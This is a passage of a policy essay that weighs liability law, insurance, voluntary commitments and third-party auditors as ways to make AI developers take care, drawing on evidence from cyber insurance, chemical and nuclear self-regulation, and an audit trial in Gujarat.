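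- The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that one caused the other.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once she shows that they are likely.

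The developer can rebut all these presumptions. It can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The directive lets countries restrict this defense, but it might succeed surprisingly often with frontier AI because developers regularly find behavior that nobody predicted.

European law would be especially useful to a family like Suzanne Adams's. The directive covers deaths, and a manufacturer's liability for a defective product isn't reduced because a third person contributed to the harm. Hill and Works might also qualify, because the directive covers medically recognized psychological harm.

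But under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or lost data. Property and data used only for work aren't covered. Purely financial loss isn't covered either, so the woman with the empty bank account would fare no better than in an American negligence case. Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company. A developer can also defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market, so the directive would be poorly suited to accidents during internal tests.

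The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, could have filled some of these gaps. It was meant to help victims, including businesses, who sue for fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and formally did so later that year. Fault claims therefore still depend on 27 national laws. French law, for example, generally allows compensation for purely financial loss much more readily than German law does.

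Even the Product Liability Directive depends on national legislation. Countries had until December 9, 2026 to write it into their own law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025, which still needed parliament's consent. Until a country adopts the directive, victims there generally can't use it against a private company. Older products also stay under the previous directive, from 1985, so the new rules won't cover many AI systems already in use until their developers substantially modify them.

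### What litigation costs and how long it takes

A claim that would succeed may still not be worth bringing. American injury lawyers often work for about a third of what the victim recovers. If a fraud cost someone $5,000, the lawyer's share would be less than $1,700, which wouldn't pay for an expert to examine an AI model. The families suing over deaths can find lawyers because a single case may be worth millions.

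The best evidence on cost and delay comes from older kinds of litigation. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert et al., 2006) reviewed 1,452 American claims. The average claim took five years from injury to resolution, and for every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went on lawyers, experts and courts. Expenses took a larger share in asbestos cases. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll et al., 2005) estimated that defendants and insurers had spent about $70bn by the end of 2002, of which 42% went to victims and the rest to lawyers and other expenses.

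These figures are old, and neither comparison is exact. Malpractice cases involve one patient and a familiar standard of care, while asbestos cases involved decades of disputes over who had exposed whom. A straightforward claim over an AI accident might cost less. *Garcia* settled about 15 months after filing, which was fast by comparison, but a developer can replace the model at issue in that time. A settlement with secret terms also gives other developers little guidance.

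High legal costs hurt compensation more than deterrence, because a developer cares about the total it expects to pay, whether the money goes to a victim or a lawyer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the threat of a long lawsuit can itself make companies more careful. The effect may be small, though, because a developer often has to defend itself even when it has done nothing wrong. Suppose the developer that expects to lose one case in four also expects $100m in legal fees after every accident, win or lose. The total cost of its best option would rise from $20m to $24m, but it would still spend only $10m on safety.

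## Whether insurers reduce harm or only spread its cost

Developers that lose in court may not pay the damages themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* reports that, by some estimates, liability insurers supply about 90% of the money tort victims receive. If AI companies buy liability insurance as other industries do, the threat of lawsuits will affect them mostly through their premiums. How careful they are will then depend partly on how insurers set those premiums.

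Ball's safe harbor would also affect insurers, because liability insurance covers only what a policyholder legally owes other people. If a certified developer no longer owed damages for most misuse, its insurer would expect few misuse claims and have little reason to ask how the developer prevents misuse. People also can't insure themselves against their own deliberate wrongdoing, such as fraud, though a developer might be able to buy cover for carelessly helping a fraudster.

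### What cover does to the incentive to take care

Moral hazard grows with the amount of cover, because the developer has less of its own money at stake. Insurers can counteract it, most directly through the premium.

Suppose the strictly liable developer in the precaution example buys a policy that covers the whole $1bn. Leaving aside the insurer's overheads and profit, the developer's costs depend on whether its safety spending affects the premium.

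| Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost if the premium ignores safety | Total cost if the premium tracks expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| $10m | $40m | $110m | $50m |
| $30m | $10m | $130m | $40m |

If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, safety spending only adds to the developer's costs, so it spends nothing on safety. The insurer then has to charge $100m to cover the claims it expects. This is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured developer would spend $30m on safety and expect total costs of only $40m. If the premium depends on expected harm, the insured developer still spends the $30m, and the insurance spreads the cost of an accident without making one more likely.

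Real premiums usually fall in between. Suppose the insurer passes on only part of each reduction in expected harm as a lower premium. The developer spends $10m on safety once the insurer passes on more than a sixth, but $30m only if the insurer passes on more than two-thirds. Some cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. On a $100m premium, that would save at most $25m, which is less than the $30m cost of the precautions.

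A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, also preserves some incentive to take care. But if the premium did not depend on safety, the deductible would have to exceed about $667m for the developer to choose the best level of care. Insurance would then cover only a third of the loss.

When insurers can't price risk precisely, they can still inspect companies, refuse to cover some and enforce the conditions of their policies. They can also make a whole industry safer. For example, American car insurers paid for crash tests and lobbied for laws requiring airbags. Scholars disagree about how often insurers find such efforts worth the money.

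### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made an influential case for insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* recounts, they pointed out that insurers already do much of the work of regulators and courts. To run their business, insurers have to estimate how much harm an activity causes, decide which precautions are worthwhile and work out who was responsible for an accident.

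Insurers also have several reasons to make their customers safer. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from any accident it prevents. Lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract more customers. An insurer that requires safety measures may also deter reckless companies, leaving it with the careful ones.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that competition weakens these incentives. If an insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival that didn't pay for the improvement can offer that client a lower premium the next year. Skeptics also point to insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or helped clients avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information. Abraham and Schwarcz don't count deductibles as a success for insurance, because a deductible is an uninsured loss. The precaution example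 supports this point, since the deductible had to cover two-thirds of the harm.

Cristian Trout tried to work out when each side is right in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (December 2025). He works for AIUC, which would benefit if policymakers accepted his conclusions. The paper states that the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research and that AIUC did not fund it. Trout adds in a shorter article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), that he completed the research before joining the company.

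Trout first asks why an uninsured company might take too little care, since an insurer can't improve the level of care at a company that already takes the right amount. He thinks AI developers have several reasons to take too little, including pressure to beat their rivals, overconfidence and a lack of experience with rare disasters.

An insurer could reduce harm by correcting for a developer's overconfidence. Suppose the developer in the precaution example thinks accidents are ten times less likely than they are. It expects $10m of harm if it spends nothing on safety, $4m if it spends $10m, and $1m if it spends $30m. With safety spending included, it expects total costs of $10m, $14m and $31m, so it spends nothing even though it is strictly liable. An insurer that knew the true risk would charge premiums of $100m, $40m and $10m for those three levels of safety spending, and a developer that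 had to pay them would spend $30m on safety.

This developer wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because even the cheapest one would seem to cost $10m for protection against $1m of expected harm. The companies that most need an insurer's judgment may therefore be the least willing to pay for it, which is one reason Trout wants insurance against AI catastrophes to be compulsory.

Safety research creates a different problem, because competitors may copy a safeguard that one developer paid for. An insurer that covers most of the industry benefits from this copying, since it gains whenever any of its clients has fewer accidents. Companies in an industry also share its reputation. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 happened at one nuclear plant but damaged the prospects of every company in the nuclear industry. Each AI developer would benefit if the others avoided a similar disaster, but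 would prefer that they pay for the prevention.

Trout finds less for insurers to add where customers are the ones at risk, and the most potential in rare disasters that harm strangers.

He then asks whether insurers would make the effort to prevent losses. They tend to work harder for large companies than for consumers or small businesses, because one inspection can prevent a bigger loss. Insurance insiders told him that policies with limits above about $100m get disproportionate attention. Specialist insurers also have a good record, as Abraham and Schwarcz accept. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, have a good record too, partly because any savings from preventing accidents go back to those policyholders.

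The liability rule also affects how much insurers do to prevent harm. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping clients win in court. A dominant insurer might even want to keep the industry's standards low, because if courts came to expect a new safeguard, every client without it would be easier to sue. Such an insurer would bring careless clients up to the usual standard without trying to raise it. In the precaution example, if courts accepted $10m of safety spending as reasonable care, the insurer would want every developer to spend $10m but would have little interest in the next $20m. Strict liability leaves less to argue about in court, so prevention becomes the better investment.

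Trout's framework explains why insurers might do well in one industry and badly in another. But Trout doesn't try to estimate the size of the effects, so the framework can't show whether insurance would make AI developers more careful overall. The record of insurers in similar markets is more useful for that.

### What happened in cyber insurance

American officials once hoped that insurers would improve computer security. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and other attacks. Insurers were supposed to learn from past claims which safeguards worked and charge less to companies that used them. They could also revise their policies every year, much faster than a government could make new rules. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that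 the market grew but did little to make companies more secure.

Liability helped to create the market for cyber insurance. A 2002 California law required companies to report breaches of personal data, so the people affected could find out and sue. In 2015, the Ponemon Institute estimated that a breached company spent an average of $1.07m on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers first covered lawsuits over data breaches and later added other losses, such as those from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment.

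Most insurers base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. They ask about security mainly through long questionnaires. A company can truthfully say that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn this on for some old accounts. A more careful competitor of the same size may pay the same premium, much like the developer whose insurer ignored its safety spending.

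In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) give some reasons why insurers didn't investigate more thoroughly. Clients and brokers want quick assessments, and an insurer that asks for more may lose them to a competitor. Insurers also have poor records of what went wrong. After an attack, the lawyers they provide sometimes stop investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff might use the information. Liability seems to have discouraged insurers from learning about dangers, much as Ramakrishnan worried it could discourage developers from discovering them.

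Insurers also failed to anticipate a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. Attackers had changed their methods, so claims from earlier years poorly predicted the new ones. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling premiums for many customers.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI. Companies have little reason to publicize harm caused by their systems, insurers may not learn that AI played a part in a loss, and the technology changes quickly. Insurers also lack agreed safeguards to require. They may do better with self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and common enough to provide useful data. For most other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff think that only rules set in advance are likely to make companies much more careful.

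Trout answers partly with evidence about profits. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims, and according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. The loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4% in 2017, even though the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks that year caused insured losses of about $3bn and $60m. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to earlier levels. Trout blames the rise on the pandemic, but the pandemic can't explain the ransomware claims that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019.

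This is good evidence that cyber insurers can stay in business, which Schwarcz and Wolff never denied. They expect crude premiums to keep insurers solvent while doing little to improve security. A ratio of 32.4% doesn't even show that insurers priced the total risk accurately, because by Trout's own guide, a ratio below 40% suggests that they charged too much. He accepts that good results across the market are weak evidence that each customer paid the right price.

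His better evidence is that many insurers now require multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication common after the 2010s. Such a requirement can work even if it doesn't affect the price of insurance, because a company without the safeguard gets no cover.

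Trout reports that insurers now also scan customers' systems continuously, sometimes with help from cloud companies that already hold the information. These scans could catch an old account without multi-factor authentication that a questionnaire would miss. To find out how many attacks an authentication requirement prevents, though, researchers would need to compare breaches at similar companies with and without one.

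Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none, because they rise with the scale of a company's activity. A developer that has to pay more for each release may release fewer dangerous systems. Under strict liability, the developer with five systems ready released three of them. If its insurer ignored safety spending, taking precautions wouldn't lower its premiums. It would face a $100m premium for each system, more than any of them would earn, and release none. That would prevent accidents, but society would also lose three systems that were worth having with $30m of precautions each.

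AI systems are easier to test than many other new sources of risk. An insurer can attack a working system to see how it fails, which is much cheaper and safer than doing the same to a nuclear plant. AIUC already tests agents this way. But a test shows only how a system responds to the attacks someone thought of, and the insurer still needs data on how often such failures cause losses and how large those losses are.

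Both sides therefore want companies to report more. They welcome California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards. Its maximum penalty is $1m, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage, so the fines alone won't deter a large developer. The reports could still help insurers set better premiums. The United States was slower to require reports on cyberattacks. Congress didn't pass a reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

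### Evidence from cars, factories and fuel tanks

Studies of motor insurance have found evidence of both moral hazard and prevention. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* reports that Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia's 2004 study of American traffic deaths found strong evidence that insurance made drivers less careful. But a 2021 study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found that drivers became 30% safer when they let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount.

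The results are compatible, because monitored drivers can save money by driving better. The results also fit the two premiums in the precaution example fairly well. But the drivers in the monitoring study had volunteered and were already safer than average, so reckless drivers might not respond as strongly. Monitoring an AI developer would also be much harder than recording a driver's speed and braking.

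Workers' compensation is a more encouraging case for people who want to combine insurance with strict liability. In the 1910s, American laws made employers responsible for injuries at work without requiring proof of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, as Trout recounts. Insurers probably contributed to the decline, but machinery, working practices and the economy also changed a great deal in that period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the decline was due to insurers.

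Trout's review found that insurance against frequent, minor pollution helped slightly at best and sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and storage tank leaks appeared to reduce harm. This fits his view that insurers make more effort when one accident could cost them a lot. The storage tank finding is also relevant to third-party harm, since a leaking tank can contaminate the water of people who never did business with its owner.

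Tanks are much easier to insure than frontier models, though. An inspector can check a tank for corrosion, and its design may stay the same for decades, whereas a developer can change a model within weeks and nobody can yet inspect it for every dangerous behavior. The record from these industries is good reason to expect insurers to reduce harm from self-driving cars and other AI systems whose failures they can observe and count, but much weaker reason to expect them to prevent a new kind of disaster.

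### The market for AI cover in 2026

Many businesses already had some insurance against AI accidents without asking for it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because the policy doesn't mention AI. A general liability policy might pay if a product containing an AI agent injured someone, and a technology company's professional liability policy might pay if its agent gave a client wrong information. American courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favor.

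Insurers have started to remove this cover. AI Central's spring 2026 newsletter article *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion but wanted the option for later.

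Smaller insurers can copy standard wording to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the forms that most American commercial insurers use, released two exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). One removes cover for physical injuries and for "advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. The other removes cover only for advertising injury. A shop whose policy has either exclusion might have to pay for its own defense if its chatbot defamed a competitor.

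AI Central argues that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government, because exclusions take effect as soon as customers renew their policies. Exclusions could change behavior quickly, since a company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to check what the chatbot says. But an exclusion doesn't set a safety standard or require an inspection. It restores the incentive the company had before it bought insurance, and only if the company notices the change. AI Central warns that many won't, because the exclusion is in the small print of the renewed policy.

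Other insurers see AI risk as a business opportunity. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. The policy covers injuries, property damage and advertising claims. In one of HSB's examples, a chatbot writes faulty instructions for installing an appliance and a customer's home floods. QBE makes safety practices a condition of cover. It insures customers against fines under the EU's AI Act only if they show that they follow the Act's governance rules. Startups such as AIUC, Armilla AI and Testudo are also competing for this business.

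CSIS reports that insurers often can't see which AI models a customer uses, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. In a 2025 assessment, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry group, found that generative AI failed three of nine common tests of whether a risk is insurable and had difficulty meeting another five. CSIS considers the lack of information the most serious failure, because insurers can't tell careful customers from careless ones without that information.

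Simultaneous claims are a bigger obstacle for insurers than the size of any single claim. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $110m from Google after an AI search summary falsely said that the state had sued the company. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company. He was more worried that a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

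Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Cyber insurance also began with small policies, and Americans now spend $16.6bn on it. Abraham also doubted that insurers make good regulators. The two positions are consistent, because an insurance market can grow very large by paying claims without preventing many of them.

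Cover for disasters is much scarcer. Trout expects existing policies to exclude losses from failures of critical infrastructure, for example, and to limit what they pay for any one claim. After talking to insurers, he estimated in 2025 that a few of them might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A $300m policy would then cost $18m to $30m, compared with $0.9m to $9m at the rates technology companies usually pay for professional liability insurance. He thought insurers would probably refuse to sell more than about $500m of cover.

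Frontier developers already struggle to insure more ordinary losses. Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they faced. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic was reportedly putting some of its own funds toward a $1.5bn settlement, though it wasn't clear how much. Larger companies such as Google and Microsoft have captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company.

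Schwarcz and Wolff's argument assumes that insurers will pay the damages developers owe. A developer that pays its own damages doesn't have the moral hazard of insurance, so strict liability can still make it careful if it can afford the damages and judges the risk correctly. Weak insurers are therefore a better reason to doubt liability for the many businesses that use AI and can buy insurance than for the few companies that develop frontier models.

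But a developer that insures itself has no independent insurer to question its estimate of the risk. A captive insurer, which the developer owns, is unlikely to question it. The overconfident developer in the example would set aside money for $10m of expected harm instead of the true $100m, and would still spend nothing on safety.

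## Whether voluntary commitments and paid auditors hold up without sanctions

A developer that insures itself can still publicly promise to take certain precautions and hire an outside auditor to check that it does. But this achieves little if the developer can drop the promise later or pick an auditor it knows to be lenient.

The precaution example shows roughly how much a developer must stand to lose before it will keep a safety promise. Suppose the developer that answers only for its customers' losses has promised to spend $30m on safety. Keeping the promise costs it $30.5m in all, while spending nothing costs it $5m, so breaking the promise saves it $25.5m. It will keep the promise only if it expects breaking it to cost more than that in lost sales, staff or investment. If outsiders have a one-in-four chance of noticing, discovery would have to cost it more than $102m. The developer is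 therefore more likely to keep its promise if an auditor raises the chance of discovery or a sanction adds to the loss that follows.

### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

American chemical companies ran one of the most closely studied voluntary programs. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the program, called Responsible Care, and required every member to adopt it.

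The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The codes required companies to follow these practices but set no targets for the results. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by phasing out a toxic solvent, or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded itself once a year, and no outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the program's first decade, the association never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

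In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the program had reduced pollution. They could do this because a federal law required manufacturers to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the association. They collected the reports of 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Then they predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far the reported emissions were above or below the prediction.

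Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. After the program began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points. The rate for members rose by about two points, which King and Lenox treat as no real change.

Some companies may have joined the program to protect themselves. When every member displays the same commitment, outsiders have more trouble telling clean companies from dirty ones. A member that caused damage could also cite the program in court as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, since the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself.

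The study doesn't prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few companies joined or left in those years, so the test might have missed a real difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. The data cover only routine emissions, and the codes were meant to prevent accidents too. The safer conclusion is that the program showed no sign of reducing members' pollution. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but membership doesn't explain the fall.

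American nuclear utilities had a similar problem after Three Mile Island and responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of experts, including staff from other utilities, to inspect and rate each plant. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO had much more force behind it than Responsible Care did. Rees described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs a plant money even if the regulator does nothing.

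The two programs differ in other ways, so sanctions may not be the only reason INPO did better. INPO sent inspectors, while chemical companies graded themselves. INPO also had fewer members, and regulation limited competition among them, so a utility could share what it learned about safety without losing customers. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete more fiercely.

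Responsible Care later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a student newspaper article on the research, includes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that a federal study credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the program. He thinks effective programs need both impartial checks and pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of regulation.

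### What AI companies promised

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test new models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The White House did not create a way to monitor whether they kept these promises.

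Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

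These figures measure disclosure better than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and a company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to protect weights hardly suited them. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because OpenAI might have run the same tests without them. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both report their pollution, but nobody had comparable records for AI.

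The study shows that well over a year after most companies signed, outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept their word, which lets a company break a promise with little consequence. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, directed at the companies they suit, and suggest that each company report after six months on what it did to fulfill them.

A company can also withdraw a promise openly. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It reasoned that if it stopped while less careful companies kept going,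 they would set the pace and the public would be no safer. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic's reasoning is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it also supports binding rules, because a rule that stopped every developer at the same point would remove the competitive disadvantage of stopping. The reasoning also shows how fragile the original pledge was, since keeping it became harder as competition grew and Anthropic could rewrite it without owing anyone anything. Replacing a pledge in public is still better than quietly ignoring it, because customers and legislators then know they can no longer rely on it.

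### When the client picks the auditor

The strongest evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required plants that could cause heavy pollution to submit an audit to the state regulator every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which for most of them was less than a proper audit would have cost. Some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

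Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, while Duflo and colleagues found that 59% did. Auditors often wrote down false figures just below the limit, perhaps because these attracted less attention than very low ones.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They chose half at random for a new system with four changes:

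| | Usual system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat fee, enough for a proper audit and a modest profit |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A 20% chance that a technical agency would return unannounced and repeat the measurements (a "back-check") |
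| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the back-checks |

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely showed that a plant met the standard. Auditors in the trial system were 80% less likely to make a false report. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly for the trial plants, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

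About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the trial plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence, from outside the randomized comparison, that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

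The trial is much stronger evidence for compulsory AI audits backed by a regulator than for voluntary ones. Every plant had to submit an audit, and the regulator could fine or close a plant that broke the rules. Without these powers, more honest reports might have changed nothing in the factories. The back-checks also depended on instruments that measure pollution reliably. No instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is, though a second auditor could repeat a sample of the first one's tests.

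### How far the rating-agency comparison goes

Critics often compare paid AI auditors to credit-rating agencies, as Zeltser did with AIUC. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling bundles of loans could go to another agency if it expected a poor rating from the first.

Duflo and colleagues mention two studies of how conflicts of interest affected credit ratings. One found that, at a single agency, the staff who monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the staff who dealt with the sellers. The gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

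Weil expects the licensed verifiers known as IVOs to face the same pressure. The comparison of incentives is persuasive, but the work is partly different. A credit rating is a forecast, so an agency can make it more favorable without stating anything false. Much of an AI audit would be checking facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described. An auditor who knowingly reported tests that were never run would be lying, which is riskier than issuing an optimistic forecast.

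In other respects, AI auditors might do worse than the rating agencies. The agencies rated thousands of securities, so investors could eventually see which ratings were wrong, while an AI auditor could approve careless developers for years before any of them had a serious accident. Investors failed to discipline the agencies even though they read the ratings and stood to lose their own money, whereas strangers who might be harmed by an AI system won't see its certificate.

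Attaching a legal benefit to good reports can also create demand for lenient auditors. Many investment funds could buy only highly rated securities, so banks needed good ratings even from agencies that investors didn't fully trust. A certificate that protected a developer from lawsuits would likewise be valuable even if people didn't fully trust the auditor. Removing the legal benefit would reduce the demand for lenient auditors, but it would also give developers less reason to hire any auditor.

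### Why people trust Underwriters Laboratories

Defenders of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers pay UL to test those products, and the arrangement seems to work.

Weil attributes the success of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) partly to its origins. Fire insurers backed it in the 1890s because they paid when buildings burned down and needed an honest assessment of electricity, which was then new and dangerous. UL earned its authority while it answered to those insurers. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but the people who buy a toaster are mostly the ones it might hurt, so they want a safety mark they can trust.

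Neither explanation fits frontier AI well. Buying a well-tested AI system doesn't stop somebody else's system from breaking into your computers. Another difference, which Weil doesn't mention, is that fire insurance covers a building whether or not anyone is to blame. The early insurers therefore cared about bad wiring even if no court would hold its maker liable. A developer's liability insurer has less reason to care about harm that the law leaves uncompensated.

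### Weil's proposal to make insurers the verifiers

Weil (2026) proposes restoring the link between checking a risk and paying for the harm it causes. The law would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and their insurers would do the work that other proposals give to IVOs. An insurer could hire the same specialists or pay an independent evaluator, which would answer to the insurer instead of the developer. The developer would get no protection from lawsuits in return.

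A variation on the precaution example shows why an insurer might be harder to fool. Suppose a strictly liable developer claims to have spent $30m on safety but has spent nothing, so the chance of an accident is 10% instead of 1%. An auditor that refuses to certify the developer loses a $2m fee. Knowingly certifying it would lose the auditor money on average only if an accident cost the auditor more than $20m in business. An insurer that believed the developer would charge about $3m for a $300m policy, but claims would average $30m. The insurer would lose $27m on average, so it has good reason to check the developer's safety spending.

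Weil proposes year-long insurance policies that cover a developer's whole operation. A large new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk. Insurers would charge more when they couldn't tell how dangerous a system was, so a developer could lower its premium by being easier to examine. Weil thinks Congress could put this scheme in place by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers.

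He offers car insurance as a precedent that does involve strangers. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure themselves against claims by people they injure. Insurers pay those claims and fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

The main weakness is that developers would still choose their insurers. The insurer with the most optimistic estimate of the risk would offer the lowest premium and tend to win the business. It would soon learn from its losses if accidents were common, but if they were rare, it could collect premiums for years before discovering its mistake. The cyber insurers' crude pricing suggests that many insurers would make little effort to check their estimates in the meantime.

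Weil also argues that the government wouldn't need expertise in AI, because it would only have to set minimum cover and make sure insurers stayed solvent. That is easier than judging a model's safety, but it still takes some technical judgment. To know whether an insurer has enough capital, a regulator needs some idea of how large the claims could be and how many clients might make them at once.

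He accepts that the incentive weakens for the most extreme risks. An insurer with a $300m policy loses no more from a $100bn disaster than from a $300m accident, so it has little more reason than a paid auditor to investigate the risk of the larger one. For these cases he would keep some direct public oversight, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones.

### How defenders would keep auditors honest

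Supporters of IVOs rely on the government to address the conflict of interest by licensing verifiers and revoking the licenses of lenient ones. In Ball's scheme, the clients of a verifier that lost its license would also lose their legal protection. Weil doubts that governments have the expertise to oversee verifiers.

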